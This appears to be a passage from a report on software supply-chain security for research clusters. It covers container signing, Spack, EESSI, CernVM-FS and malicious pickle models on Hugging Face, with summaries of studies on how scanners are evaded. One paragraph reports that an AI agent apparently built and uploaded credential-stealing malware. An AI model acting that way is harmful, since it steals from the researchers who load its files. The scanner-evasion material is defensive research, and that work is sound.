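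In these larger projects, nobody can move an existing tag, except `latest`, to a different image. A job script that requests `trainer:2.4` therefore gets the same image every time, even if it doesn't specify a digest. Tags that begin with `dev-` last for 90 days.

An ORCID is good evidence of who uploaded an image, assuming nobody has stolen the account, but it doesn't show which source code went into the image or which machine built it. SOTERIA therefore recorded much less about an image's provenance than an SLSA record does, although it required far less work from researchers.

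*SOTERIA* (Golnaraghi, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) reports that by July 2023, OSG Hub held 28,261 different images in 430 repositories and had served about 78.4 million pulls. That is an average of nearly 2,800 pulls per image, so most requests must have come from automated jobs. Researchers therefore depended on the registry, but the figures don't measure how many of them read its security information.

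By then the team was scanning images with Trivy, which comes with Harbor, and CrowdStrike Falcon, a commercial scanner. It also planned to list all the software in each image, convert every public image to a SIF file, and record which images ran where. It wanted to offer mirrors containing only images that were signed or had no critical known vulnerabilities, though it is unclear whether anyone built one. Administrators could have pointed a whole cluster at such a mirror without asking each user to check anything.

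Bockelman said in 2023 that SOTERIA was a research project that would end, but that the registry would last much longer. The OSG Consortium's *OSG Hub Maintenance* (2025) records work on the registry in November 2025, and the consortium was still running it in 2026. The scanning and hosting have a permanent home because the team built them on a service that other people already needed.

Clusters that share a registry also lose it at the same time. A power failure during a thunderstorm in Madison took OSG Hub down at about one in the morning on 16 May 2026. Bockelman's goal in 2023 had been to move the service to a second site within 30 minutes. The OSG Consortium's *Kubernetes systems outage* (2026) shows that Harbor was only coming back nearly 16 hours later, after staff travelled to the data centre and found that 20 machines would not restart. Researchers who had saved their images as SIF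 files on their own clusters could keep working.

### The SKA's rules for images

The SKA Observatory, which is building two large radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, has more control over its software than a university cluster does, because its developers write much of the code and its own machines build the images. SKA's *OCI Supply Chain* describes how these machines sign each image as they build it. The observatory moved its images to Harbor partly because Harbor displays the signatures and can refuse to supply images that are unsigned or have critical vulnerabilities.

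SKA's systems can check containers again before starting them. The observatory runs services on Kubernetes, where a central controller decides whether to admit each container. Users can't avoid this check by compiling their own copy of the software, as they could with Apptainer.

SKA's signature shows that an image came from SKA's build machines. Like LiteLLM's signature, it would still be valid on a malicious image if an attacker took over the build. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) built a signature-checking system for Kubernetes and examined which attacks it could stop in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*. The system admits an image only if the signature matches the digest, the signer is on an approved list, and a public log contains the signature with a timestamp from when the certificate was valid. These checks stop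 attackers who can upload to the registry but aren't approved signers, and anyone who alters the image on its way to the cluster.

An attacker who steals an approved developer's login can still sign an image that passes the check. The signature then appears in the log, where somebody can notice it, but the image may already be running. Fotiou and colleagues suggest admitting an image only after its log entry has reached a certain age, to leave time to raise an alarm. Like a cooldown for Python packages, this also delays urgent fixes. They describe the extra computing as negligible, but the only timing they report is that log entries took about 12 minutes to appear.

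SKA's arrangement covered images that the project built itself, and its developers planned to extend it to images from outside. The regional centres that will give astronomers access to the telescopes' data already had many tests stored as images in GitLab and elsewhere. SKA's *Pull containers from alternate repositories for CANFAR Science Platform* asked developers to let the centres' analysis platform accept images from registries other than Harbor, because the existing tests could not run on it otherwise. Images pulled directly from those registries would miss Harbor's checks, so to keep the same protection the centres would have had to copy every test image into Harbor or check signatures on the platform itself.

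### Scanner findings, rebuilds and old images

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks up their versions in databases of known flaws. It finds old software much better than new malware. When the malicious LiteLLM image appeared on 21 October, no database could yet have listed it, so a rule blocking images with critical vulnerabilities would not have kept it out.

A clean scan result can also go out of date even if the image doesn't change. CERN's registry team describes the problem as "Zero vulnerabilities at pull time, but days later?" The UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) scans images when users upload them and at intervals afterward, according to its *Harbor Private Docker Registry*. These repeat scans cover only the registry's copy, so once the student has a SIF file in her home directory, she won't hear about a new flaw unless she checks again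 or the cluster's staff scan users' files.

Suppose a new scan finds a critical flaw in her image's encryption library. She can rebuild the image with a repaired version, but unless her recipe pins everything else, the rebuild will also bring in newer Python packages, and her numerical results may change. She then has to repeat her tests, sign the new file, update the job scripts and tell her colleagues. This work may be unnecessary if the flaw is in a function her job never uses. A severity rating describes the flaw in general, so somebody has to read the details to learn whether it matters for a training job that serves no outside users.

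Automatic blocking causes the most trouble for people reproducing old results. By now, a scanner will report a critical vulnerability in almost any image from a paper published a few years ago. If the registry blocks that image, nobody can repeat the experiment with the original software, because patching the image changes the software. It is better to keep the old image available by its digest, with a recorded exception, and to run it on a compute node without internet access and with an empty home directory. Harbor lets project administrators exempt individual vulnerabilities, but they have to decide each case and review it from time to time.

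Images can also disappear when a registry closes. Singularity Hub, which one person had maintained since 2016, shut down in April 2021 with more than 9 terabytes of containers. *Singularity Hub Archive* (Vanessasaurus, 2021) explains that the maintainer had moved them to an archive, so the old addresses continued to work. Researchers who rely on a small registry can't count on its maintainer to do the same, so they should store a copy of any image that a publication depends on.

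Signing keys need looking after for just as long. If the student loses her private key, nobody can recover it. Her old signatures remain valid, but she needs a new key to sign the next version, and everyone who checks her images needs the new fingerprint. Certificates allow a stolen key to be revoked, and Apptainer can check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid. But the check fails if the issuer doesn't respond, so it won't work on compute nodes without internet access.

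Control lists also cause problems with old images, because Apptainer rejects signatures made by Singularity versions before 3.6.0, whose format is insecure. An administrator can accept these signatures temporarily, or someone can inspect and re-sign each image.

### The EBRAINS measurements

Researchers sometimes avoid containers because they expect them to be slow. In *HPC Containers for EBRAINS*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true for EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience. They built one Apptainer image for CPUs and one for GPUs, and ran both unchanged on two clusters, Karolina in the Czech Republic and JURECA-DC in Germany. They compared the images' performance with that of software installed directly on each cluster, using communication tests and two nerve-cell simulators, Arbor and NEURON.

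| Test | Container compared with direct installation |
|---|---|
| Starting a program on many computers | Slower on Karolina, about twice as fast on JURECA-DC |
| Sending small messages between two computers | Less than 0.05 microseconds slower |
| Combining large amounts of data across GPUs | Within 1.3 per cent |
| Arbor and NEURON on ordinary processors | No systematic difference |
| Arbor on GPUs | 12 to 19 per cent slower |

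The container started faster than the cluster's own software on JURECA-DC partly because that software was misconfigured. The administrators corrected the misconfiguration after the comparison uncovered it.

The slowdown on GPUs is large enough to matter. On one Karolina computer, Arbor took 234.8 seconds in the container and 198.6 seconds without it. If the student's fine-tuning job slowed down by the same proportion, 100 hours of GPU time would become 118. Singh and colleagues could not explain the difference, which may come from mismatched software versions rather than from Apptainer. They built the image with version 12.2 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, so that it would run on as many clusters as possible, but the clusters used 12.4 and 13.0. The compiler in the image was also older.

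The tests did not include training an AI model. The most relevant one for the student measured combining data across GPUs, which a multi-GPU training job does constantly, and the container hardly slowed it. She would still benefit from timing a short run with and without the container before she commits a large allocation.

The study did not measure signing either. Apptainer checks a signature by reading and hashing the whole SIF file, which probably takes seconds for a small image and perhaps a minute for a very large one on a busy file system. That delay is minor if the student checks once after downloading, but it could become noticeable if a control list makes hundreds of computers check the same file whenever a job starts.

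Getting full speed from a container can also take expert help. If the software in an image can't use the cluster's fast network properly, it may switch to a slower connection without an error message. Singh and colleagues had to read detailed logs to rule this out, and they plan to automate the check for researchers who wouldn't know what to look for.

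## Software built and distributed by the platform: Spack, EESSI and CernVM-FS

With a container, the student's group has to maintain most of an operating system. Clusters have long offered an alternative, in which staff compile common programs once and users load them as modules. Support teams used to do this separately for each cluster, often compiling the same programs as other teams. Several projects now let them share the work.

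Spack is a package manager for supercomputers. It compiles software from recipes and also offers precompiled binaries. The CernVM File System (CernVM-FS), which CERN developed to distribute its experiments' software, shows the same read-only directory on every computer that connects to it. The European Environment for Scientific Software Installations (EESSI) is a community that builds software and distributes it through CernVM-FS. *Keeping the P in HPC* (Hoste, 2026) reports that EESSI offered about 650 programs in February 2026, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, on clusters, cloud machines and laptops.

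### How Spack identifies a build

A Spack recipe is a Python file that describes how to build one program. For each version, it gives the hash of the source code:

```
version("2.4.1", sha256="9c1e...")
```

Spack downloads the source and stops if its hash differs from the one in the recipe. Users can turn this check off, and recipes can also offer a development version that follows a branch and so has no fixed hash.

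A recipe leaves many choices open, such as the compiler, the processor and the version of each dependency. Spack settles all of them before building, then hashes the full configuration, including the recipe and every dependency's configuration. The hash becomes part of the package's name, as in `gcc-runtime-12.3.0-s2nqujezsce4x6uhtvxscu7jhewqzztx`. If the student changes one option of a library, every program that depends on it, even indirectly, gets a new hash. She can keep the old and new builds installed side by side and record exactly which one she used.

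This hash identifies the build instructions, not the resulting file. Two machines can follow the same instructions and produce different bytes, and a tampered compiler on one of them wouldn't change the hash. Each binary in Spack's public cache therefore comes with a manifest, a signed file that contains the SHA-256 hash of the compressed program.

### From a pull request to a signed binary

Suppose the student wants to add her group's scoring package to Spack. She writes a recipe and opens a pull request, a proposal to change the project's files on GitHub. Spack's documentation on package signing describes what happens next:

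1. Ordinary build machines compile the package and put the result in a quarantined storage area. They don't sign it, because anyone can open a pull request.
2. A member of a trusted group reviews the change, and an automated account merges it into a protected branch.
3. The merge starts a new build on protected machines, which accept jobs only from protected branches. The build job checks the signatures on the package's dependencies, compiles the package and signs the manifest with an intermediate key.
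4. A separate job, which compiles nothing, checks all the intermediate signatures and stops if any of them fails. It then replaces them with signatures from the project's public key pair and uploads the manifests to the public cache.
5. When somebody installs the package, Spack checks the manifest against the keys that person has chosen to trust and refuses the package if none of them matches.

The separation is needed because of step 1. Compiling a package runs code that comes with it, since the recipe is a Python program and the source usually includes build scripts. If the machines that build pull requests held the signing key, a stranger could propose a package whose build script copied the key into the build log. Nobody would have to approve the proposal, because the build runs before the review. The stranger could then sign malicious packages on their own computer, and Spack would accept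 them on any computer that trusts the key.

A key can also leak by accident. Spack used to save each build job's settings in a text file and upload it with the results. Stoppels and Wittenburg point out in *Fix security issue in CI* that the file could contain the private signing key, which anyone could have read on a public build service.

The public-facing private key is now available only to the job in step 4, so it cannot end up inside a package. The intermediate key is still inside the container where each approved package compiles. Spack's developers write that this key is never exposed to unreviewed code, but their reviewers handle hundreds of pull requests a month and can hardly read the full source of every new release. If a malicious release got past them, its build script could steal the intermediate key and sign other packages. The job in step 4 would accept those packages if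 the attacker also put them in the storage area where build jobs leave their results.

Spack's developers acknowledge that they designed the system mainly to guard against mistakes and do not systematically address malicious insiders. Amazon's cloud has one intermediate key, and each partner institution with protected machines, such as the University of Oregon, has its own. A few core developers can decrypt the public-facing key. If it leaked, they would have to revoke it, examine every package signed since the leak and perhaps rebuild them all. Every user would then have to install the new key.

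Users can weaken the protection themselves. Spack's example for setting up a public cache includes a command that downloads the cache's keys and trusts all of them. An attacker who controlled the cache at the time could supply a key along with the packages, so the student should check the key's fingerprint, as she would for an Apptainer image. By default, Spack also compiles from source if the cache doesn't have the package she wants, in which case the source hash in the recipe protects her instead of the signature.

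### How CernVM-FS checks every file

CernVM-FS distributes installed programs instead of packages. A publisher installs and tests software on one machine, then publishes all the changes together as a numbered revision. The system compresses each file, stores it under its hash, and records its name and hash in a catalogue. Large directories have their own catalogues, whose hashes are stored in the catalogue above. CernVM-FS's *Implementation Notes* explain that the publisher only has to sign a short manifest containing the hash of the top catalogue, even for a repository with millions of files.

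A toy hash shows why one signature is enough. For two numbers x and y, work out 3x + 7y and keep the last two digits. Suppose a repository has two Python files, with hashes 41 and 17, and two PyTorch files, with hashes 58 and 26:

```
Python catalogue     lists 41 and 17     3×41 + 7×17 = 242     hash 42
PyTorch catalogue    lists 58 and 26     3×58 + 7×26 = 356     hash 56
top catalogue        lists 42 and 56     3×42 + 7×56 = 518     hash 18
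manifest             contains 18         signed by the publisher
```

The operator of a mirror replaces the first PyTorch file with a malicious one whose hash is 71. The student's computer rejects the file because the PyTorch catalogue lists 58. If the operator also edits that catalogue to list 71, the catalogue's own hash changes from 56 to 95, but the top catalogue still lists 56. If the operator edits the top catalogue as well, its hash changes from 18 to 91. The manifest still contains 18, and the operator can't sign a new manifest without the publisher's key.

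With the toy hash, the operator could easily make a malicious file whose hash is also 58, but a real hash function makes that infeasible. The manifest, catalogues and files form a Merkle tree, so the computer can check a PyTorch file using only the manifest, two catalogues and the file itself, without the Python files. Hoste found that importing TensorFlow requires about 3,470 files, totalling about 1.1 gigabytes. CernVM-FS checks each file when it first arrives, and later imports read it from a local cache.

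The student doesn't have to run a command for any of this, whereas Apptainer normally doesn't check an image's signature unless she tells it to. The mirrors don't have to be trustworthy. By default, clients also ignore the setuid permission on files in the repository, as Apptainer does for images.

According to CernVM-FS's *Security Considerations*, the client fully trusts its local cache and doesn't check files again when it reads them, so an intruder with root on a compute node could change them there. CernVM-FS also uses the SHA-1 hash function by default. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A mirror operator can't use that method to forge a replacement for an existing file, but someone who persuaded a publisher to accept a specially prepared file could later swap it for another with the same hash. CernVM-FS supports newer hash functions, although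 its developers generally advise against changing the default.

### Replacing a stolen key

The key that signs the manifest must be available on the publishing machine, where an intruder might find it. CernVM-FS therefore uses a second key, the master key, to sign a list of the keys that may publish. Computers that read the repository need only the public half of the master key. If somebody steals the publishing key, the repository's owners make a new one and sign a new list.

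That isn't quite enough, because an attacker who could show a cluster the old list might keep using the stolen key until the list expired. Lists last 30 days by default, or seven if the master key is on a smart card, a device that signs files but never reveals the key. Administrators can also block the stolen key immediately. A computer that already has a malicious revision in its cache could still use that revision, so they also need a rule that refuses every revision below a chosen number.

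Spack and CernVM-FS both use one key for daily work and another that they expose less:

| Key | Where it is | What replacing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spack's intermediate keys | On protected build machines | The developers issue a new key, and users do nothing |
| Spack's public-facing key | Encrypted, open only to the final signing job | Every user installs a new public key |
| CernVM-FS publishing key | On the publishing machine | The owners sign a new list, and clusters need no new public key |
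| CernVM-FS master key | Preferably on a smart card | Every cluster needs a new public key |

CernVM-FS's *Creating a Repository (Stratum 0)* warns that the last of these changes can be very difficult to make quickly when many organisations run the computers. EESSI's instructions for mirror operators show that it distributes its public key through a configuration repository at CERN. This should make replacing the key faster, but clusters also have to trust the people who control CERN's repository.

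### Who may publish in EESSI

The design that EESSI (2020) presented at a CernVM-FS meeting already separated building from publishing, because some installations take a very long time or fail and have to be restarted. The developers also expected to use build machines at different sites, and noted that this mattered for trust and security. EESSI's *Project Governance* now divides the work among three teams. A builder reviews the student's pull request, checks that it won't run unwanted code, and tells a bot to compile the program for every supported processor. A deployer checks the list of resulting files for anything unexpected and uploads the archives. An ingester checks the contents again and approves their import into the central server, which publishes them.

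The rules don't require three different people to do this. The second and third checks also rely mainly on lists of files. A careful deployer might have noticed `litellm_init.pth` in the March release of LiteLLM, but a malicious line inside an ordinary Python file wouldn't appear in those lists.

EESSI also differs from Spack in that it distributes the build made for the pull request. Its maintainers merge the request only after that build is in the repository, whereas Spack compiles the merged recipe again on protected machines. EESSI's approach saves computing time but makes the builder's first review more important.

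The bot has built everything in EESSI's production repository since 2023, about 30,000 installations. A June presentation (EESSI, 2026) lists "Credentials not well protected" among the bot's shortcomings, along with few automated tests and a need for full access to pull requests. The developers were already writing a replacement. The bot's archives have signatures, but as in LiteLLM's October release, an attacker who controlled the build process might be able to get a malicious archive signed.

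Each installation includes the recipe, the patches and other files that record how EESSI built it. The hash tree covers these files too, so a mirror can't alter them. They are useful for finding out what went into a program, but they come from the same build machine, so an attacker who controlled that machine could falsify both the program and its records.

### Canada's prebuilt Python packages

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports the country's national clusters, centrally builds the Python packages that AI researchers mostly use. Its staff compile them for the clusters' hardware and distribute them through CernVM-FS as wheels, the usual format for ready-to-install Python packages.

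To use only these copies, the student adds `--no-index` to pip's install command. If she forgets, as the Digital Research Alliance of Canada explains, pip searches PyPI as well and takes the newest version it finds. The Alliance adds a label to its own version numbers, which makes pip prefer its copy when both places have the same version. Suppose it had offered LiteLLM 1.82.6 on 24 March:

```
Alliance: 1.82.6+computecanada    PyPI: 1.82.6    pip takes the Alliance's copy
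Alliance: 1.82.6+computecanada    PyPI: 1.82.8    pip takes PyPI's copy
```

Without the option, a student who thought she was using the cluster's safe copy would have installed the stealer. The 2022 name-squatting attack on PyTorch's nightly builds exploited the same practice of searching two places at once.

Staff also have to obtain the source code for the software they build. Compute Canada's *build_wheels.sh* script, which builds the wheels, downloads a package from PyPI by default and uses the latest version unless staff specify another. It also builds all the dependencies it downloads.

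If a staff member had run this script for LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October, it could have fetched the source archive of version 1.107.0. The attacker had altered that archive's build settings so that any build would include the stealer. The script would have produced a wheel with the Alliance's label. Because the script installs each new wheel and tries to import it, it would then have started the stealer under the staff member's account. The wheel might also have remained available to users after PyPI froze the original.

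### Does central building make software safer?

Compiling software centrally does not remove malicious code from the source. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library, after Debian and Fedora had compiled the compromised code and distributed it in test versions. Their build systems worked correctly, and checking the source against a pinned hash would not have caught the backdoor.

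Most of the benefit comes from the time and attention that central building adds. Someone has to propose a new version, someone else has to review it, and machines have to compile it, so it usually reaches users long after the few hours in which most known malicious releases were online. Nobody intended this delay as a cooldown, and it disappears if staff build a release on the day it comes out. VUB's central modules escaped the March attack only because nobody had installed LiteLLM there. An explicit rule against building releases less than a week old would be more dependable.

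One shared copy is also easier to clean up than hundreds of separate ones. After the LiteLLM attacks, clusters had to search home directories or ask users to check their own environments. If a malicious program is in a CernVM-FS repository, the publisher knows which revision introduced it and can remove it for everyone. EESSI's policies allow this, and a user who tries to load the removed program gets an error message. Removing the program would not delete copies that users have made in their own containers, or recover any keys it had already stolen.

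This arrangement also helps attackers. EESSI is available on systems in Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and several other countries, and in February its developers were adding it to a common platform for Europe's supercomputers. Clients check for a new revision every four minutes by default, so a malicious change could reach many of these systems soon after the mirrors had copied it, and every signature and hash would be valid. An attacker who altered a common library in place would also affect researchers who hadn't installed or updated anything. CernVM-FS relies on publishers to add new versions without changing old ones, and the hash tree doesn't enforce this.

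GitHub permissions are especially important here because one owner's token was enough to defeat LiteLLM's protections. EESSI's owners set the permissions on its repositories and manage its bots' access. A token stolen from an owner could therefore be very useful to an attacker, although the central server and its signing key are separate from GitHub.

Users need to place less trust in build machines if each build produces evidence that outsiders can check. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes a system that compiles software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields a program from the machine's administrator and can prove which program ran. A user can then confirm that a binary came from particular source code without trusting the machine's operator. The prototype compiled even Clang, a very large compiler, without changes to its source. It added 42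 seconds at the start and 14 per cent to the build time. The system would expose a build machine that inserted its own code, but it would still have certified the backdoored version of xz, because that binary did come from the source code supplied.

For established software, central building is probably safer than letting each student install from PyPI, provided that staff choose versions deliberately and keep strangers' builds away from the keys. It replaces many small risks with a rare but much larger one. This is reasonable if the platform protects its few build systems better than hundreds of students can protect their laptops. EESSI's description of its bot suggests that its work on protecting build systems is unfinished.

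### Staff time, tuned builds and users' own copies

Support teams have trouble keeping up with software installation requests even without extra security checks. Hoste reports that requests doubled in about five years while staffing remained limited. EuroHPC JU (2025), the European Union's supercomputing body, says EESSI was created partly because teams could no longer keep up.

Sharing the work reduces duplication but still leaves many builds. EESSI supports 14 types of processor and, when Hoste counted, had more than 1,700 installations for each, or about 25,000 in total. A security fix in one library can require 14 new builds, plus rebuilds of any programs that contain their own copy of the old code.

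The separate builds exist because they make programs faster. Hoste ran the same version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, on a 192-core AMD computer with different compiler settings. GROMACS ran 78 per cent faster with the processor's newest instructions than with the most portable ones, so a simulation that took 100 hours would take about 56. A fine-tuning job would probably gain less, since it does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, but speed gains like this are why clusters don't simply copy binaries from PyPI.

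Spack's binaries often contain the path of the directory where they were built, so Spack rewrites these paths during installation. Spack's *Build Caches* explains that this fails if the new path is too long for the space available, and the user then has to compile the program. The rewriting also changes files after Spack has checked the archive, so an administrator can't later compare them directly with the signed hash.

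Security fixes can conflict with reproducibility, as they do for containers. EESSI's policies let it rebuild a vulnerable program, but only after weighing the fix against researchers' need for an unchanged version. EESSI keeps at least two generations of its software in production. It gives at least a year's warning before removing an old generation, and archives a usable copy first. A researcher who returns to a project several years later may therefore have to use the archived software, with all the flaws it had at the time.

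New AI packages are the hardest to provide centrally. If the student needs a library released that morning, she can ask support to build it and wait. The University of Alberta's *Loading Python and Virtual Environments* also describes a quicker route for packages that contain only Python code. She can download the package from PyPI on a login node and install it herself. The Alliance builds wheels only for the three most recent Python versions on its systems, so someone with an older project may be unable to use a central copy.

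Researchers who use EESSI can also get software that isn't in its main collection. *EESSI CI/CD Webinar* (O'Cais, 2026) presents a separate repository, mostly for test releases, where developers have more control over what they publish. Users can also compile programs on top of EESSI's compilers and libraries. If the student did this, she would get the shared parts through CernVM-FS, which checks every file, but her own addition would be only as safe as the source she chose. If she installs it in a Python environment that also uses the central packages, a startup file in her addition can still run whenever she starts Python there.

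## Hugging Face Hub: model files that can run code

The student's job needs a model as well as the programs that EESSI and Canada's wheel collection supply. She downloads it from Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish a repository of weights, settings and sometimes Python code. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

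Some model files run code when loaded, and some repositories include code that the loading software needs. Either can do as much damage as a malicious Python package.

### How a saved model runs a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it by default for models. A model in memory consists of many connected objects, such as layers, settings and tables of weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding these objects, and Python follows those instructions in order when somebody loads the file.

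Many of the instructions create simple values such as numbers or pieces of text. Others find a function by its name and call it. PyTorch needs these because a table of weights isn't one of Python's basic types, so the file has to call a PyTorch function that builds the table. The format doesn't limit which functions a file may call. These are the main instructions in a harmless file, with two bookkeeping steps left out:

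```
GLOBAL    print                     find the function called "print"
UNICODE   "Hello from the model"    take this piece of text
REDUCE                              call the function with the text
STOP                                finish loading
```

If the student loads this file, the greeting appears on her screen, although she only asked Python to open a file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates a similar file, which prints a message and then returns the data the user expected, so the user's program carries on as usual. A malicious file calls a more dangerous function in the same way. It can only call functions that are already on the student's computer, but this restriction hardly limits an attacker, because Python has built-in functions that run any text as code.

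### Code that the user agrees to run

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, contains the code for common architectures (the ways a model's layers fit together). A group with a new architecture can put its own Python files in the model's repository, along with a settings file that gives their location. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user sets the option `trust_remote_code=True`. A student in a hurry may copy that option from the model's page without reading the files.

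ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a fake version of a small Llama model on 24 November 2026. The model's settings pointed to Python files that stole credentials before Transformers read any weights. The repository also contained the same code in two pickle files. PyTorch's current defaults would have blocked the pickle files, but those defaults don't apply to Python files that the user has agreed to run.

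JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. By testing the malware on its own machine, the agent published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that had no weights, and the Hub displayed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

The malware sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face. A research cluster can't block Hugging Face or GitHub entirely, so ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from the Hub and blocking uploads. The student should also pin the repository she downloads from to the revision she has read.

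### The Hub's own defences

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository whenever the owner changes something, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. One scanner, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, doesn't detect pickle attacks, as Hugging Face acknowledges. A second scanner reads the instructions in each pickle without running them, lists next to the file the functions they refer to, and highlights any that look suspicious. The Hub also displays results from Protect AI and JFrog. Code in a model file is often legitimate, so JFrog's scanner examines what the code does to try to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

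If a scanner marks a file as unsafe, the Hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning is weak evidence that the file is safe. Hugging Face describes pickle scanning as "not 100% foolproof".

Two other defences don't depend on recognising malware. In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores weights without any instructions. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, follows pickle instructions but refuses any function outside a short list that ordinary PyTorch models need.

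### How much pickle is left

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, examined the file formats in 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent still contained pickle files, and 21 per cent of the models existed only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories containing pickles received about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but that figure exaggerates the danger because most of them also offered safetensors versions, which users may have loaded instead.

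Developers of newer language models mostly publish safetensors files, but people who fine-tune the models often add a pickle containing their training settings. The student could do this herself without realising it, and anyone who opened her settings file would have to trust her.

Researchers have found few malicious models compared with the size of the Hub. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one earlier search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Those five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. These counts are not estimates of all the malware on the Hub, because each team could report only what its method detected and Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them.

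Popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that fake copies of the language model Qwen2 mined cryptocurrency for an attacker, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

### Two tests of the scanners

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, tested four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, the Hub's own pickle scanner, and Protect AI's online service. In one experiment, every file contained an obviously malicious command, but the team packaged the pickle data in 22 ways that popular libraries can load. All four scanners missed the command in 19 of the 22. Another experiment used ordinary packaging but 133 less familiar functions that could help an attacker run commands or read and write files. Protect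 AI's scanner missed 89 per cent of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

Some of the test files made scanners stop with an error. A platform that scans models should therefore reject any file whose scan does not finish.

Pradhan and colleagues ran a larger test, which they published in July 2026. They used 3,000 popular text-generation models as harmless examples and added malicious code to copies of others, making 1,000 malicious models for each of three kinds of attack. They then tried five open-source tools:

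| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | List of permitted functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions, with further analysis | 3,000 | 2,834 |

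Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94 per cent of the harmless ones, so the student would learn almost nothing from its warnings. The researchers also uploaded a few sample models to the Hub, which five scanners examined. The Hub's pickle scanner marked two of the three kinds of attack as suspicious, and the other four scanners flagged none.

The attacks in both studies were designed to get past scanners, so the results don't show how the tools perform against ordinary malware. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious models from an earlier collection. Both scanners are worth running because they catch copies of well-known attacks.

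PyTorch's loader also did better than its score suggests. All 961 attacks it missed were of one kind, which works only if the victim has already installed a malicious Python package. An attacker who can get such a package installed can usually run code without a model. The loader blocked every attack of the other two kinds unless the user had turned it off.

### Why a list of forbidden functions falls short

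A complete list of forbidden functions would have to include every function that can do harm, in every library that might be on the user's computer. Only a few Python functions are obviously meant to run code or commands, but many others call them internally, for example to open a help page or test a program, and an attacker can use one of those instead. Liu and colleagues found their 133 in just Python's standard library and three common packages. Many have harmless-sounding names, so a user reading the Hub's list of functions is unlikely to recognise them as dangerous.

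Scanner developers can add unsafe functions to their blocklists after somebody reports them, but this takes time and new libraries keep appearing. Protect AI updated its scanner after hearing from Liu and colleagues. When Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 models built with functions from the study by Liu and colleagues, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

A list of permitted functions blocks unfamiliar functions, but it also blocks harmless models that need them. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 per cent had at least one model that PyTorch's loader would refuse. Library developers often respond by turning off this restriction. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this to load its own models, so a student who uses it loses the protection without choosing to.

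False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are so rare. In the search of 760,000 models, roughly one in 8,400 was malicious. At that rate, a platform that checked 84,000 uploads would receive about ten malicious models. A scanner that caught all ten but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would also produce about 840 false warnings, and staff would have to examine every warning to find the ten correct ones.

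### PickleBall's separate list for each library

PickleBall reduces this problem by making separate lists for each library. Before anyone loads a flair model, PickleBall analyzes flair's source code, starting with the class that defines the model. It looks up the types of object that the class contains, then the types inside those, and so on. It also records which functions flair needs to rebuild these objects. For flair, this produced a list of 1,186 things a model file may import and a list of 62 functions it may call.

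PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file refers to something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall inserts an empty substitute and stops the program only if code tries to use the substitute. This lets it load a harmless model that contains, for example, an unneeded training record.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models, nearly all of which other researchers had found on the Hub, and 252 legitimate ones. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the legitimate ones (79.8 per cent), which gave the same results as with the normal loader. PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 legitimate ones (62.3 per cent).

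| Library | Legitimate models | Loaded by PyTorch's weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The failures are concentrated in a few libraries. Many of the YOLO models failed because they refer to the same code by two names, and PickleBall had listed only one. The sample contains many YOLO models, so the overall figure of 79.8 per cent isn't a good guide to the whole Hub. In the July 2026 test, PyTorch's loader refused fewer than 2 per cent of the harmless text-generation models. A group that works only with language models would therefore rarely have a harmless model refused, while one that works with images or speech might have this happen every week.

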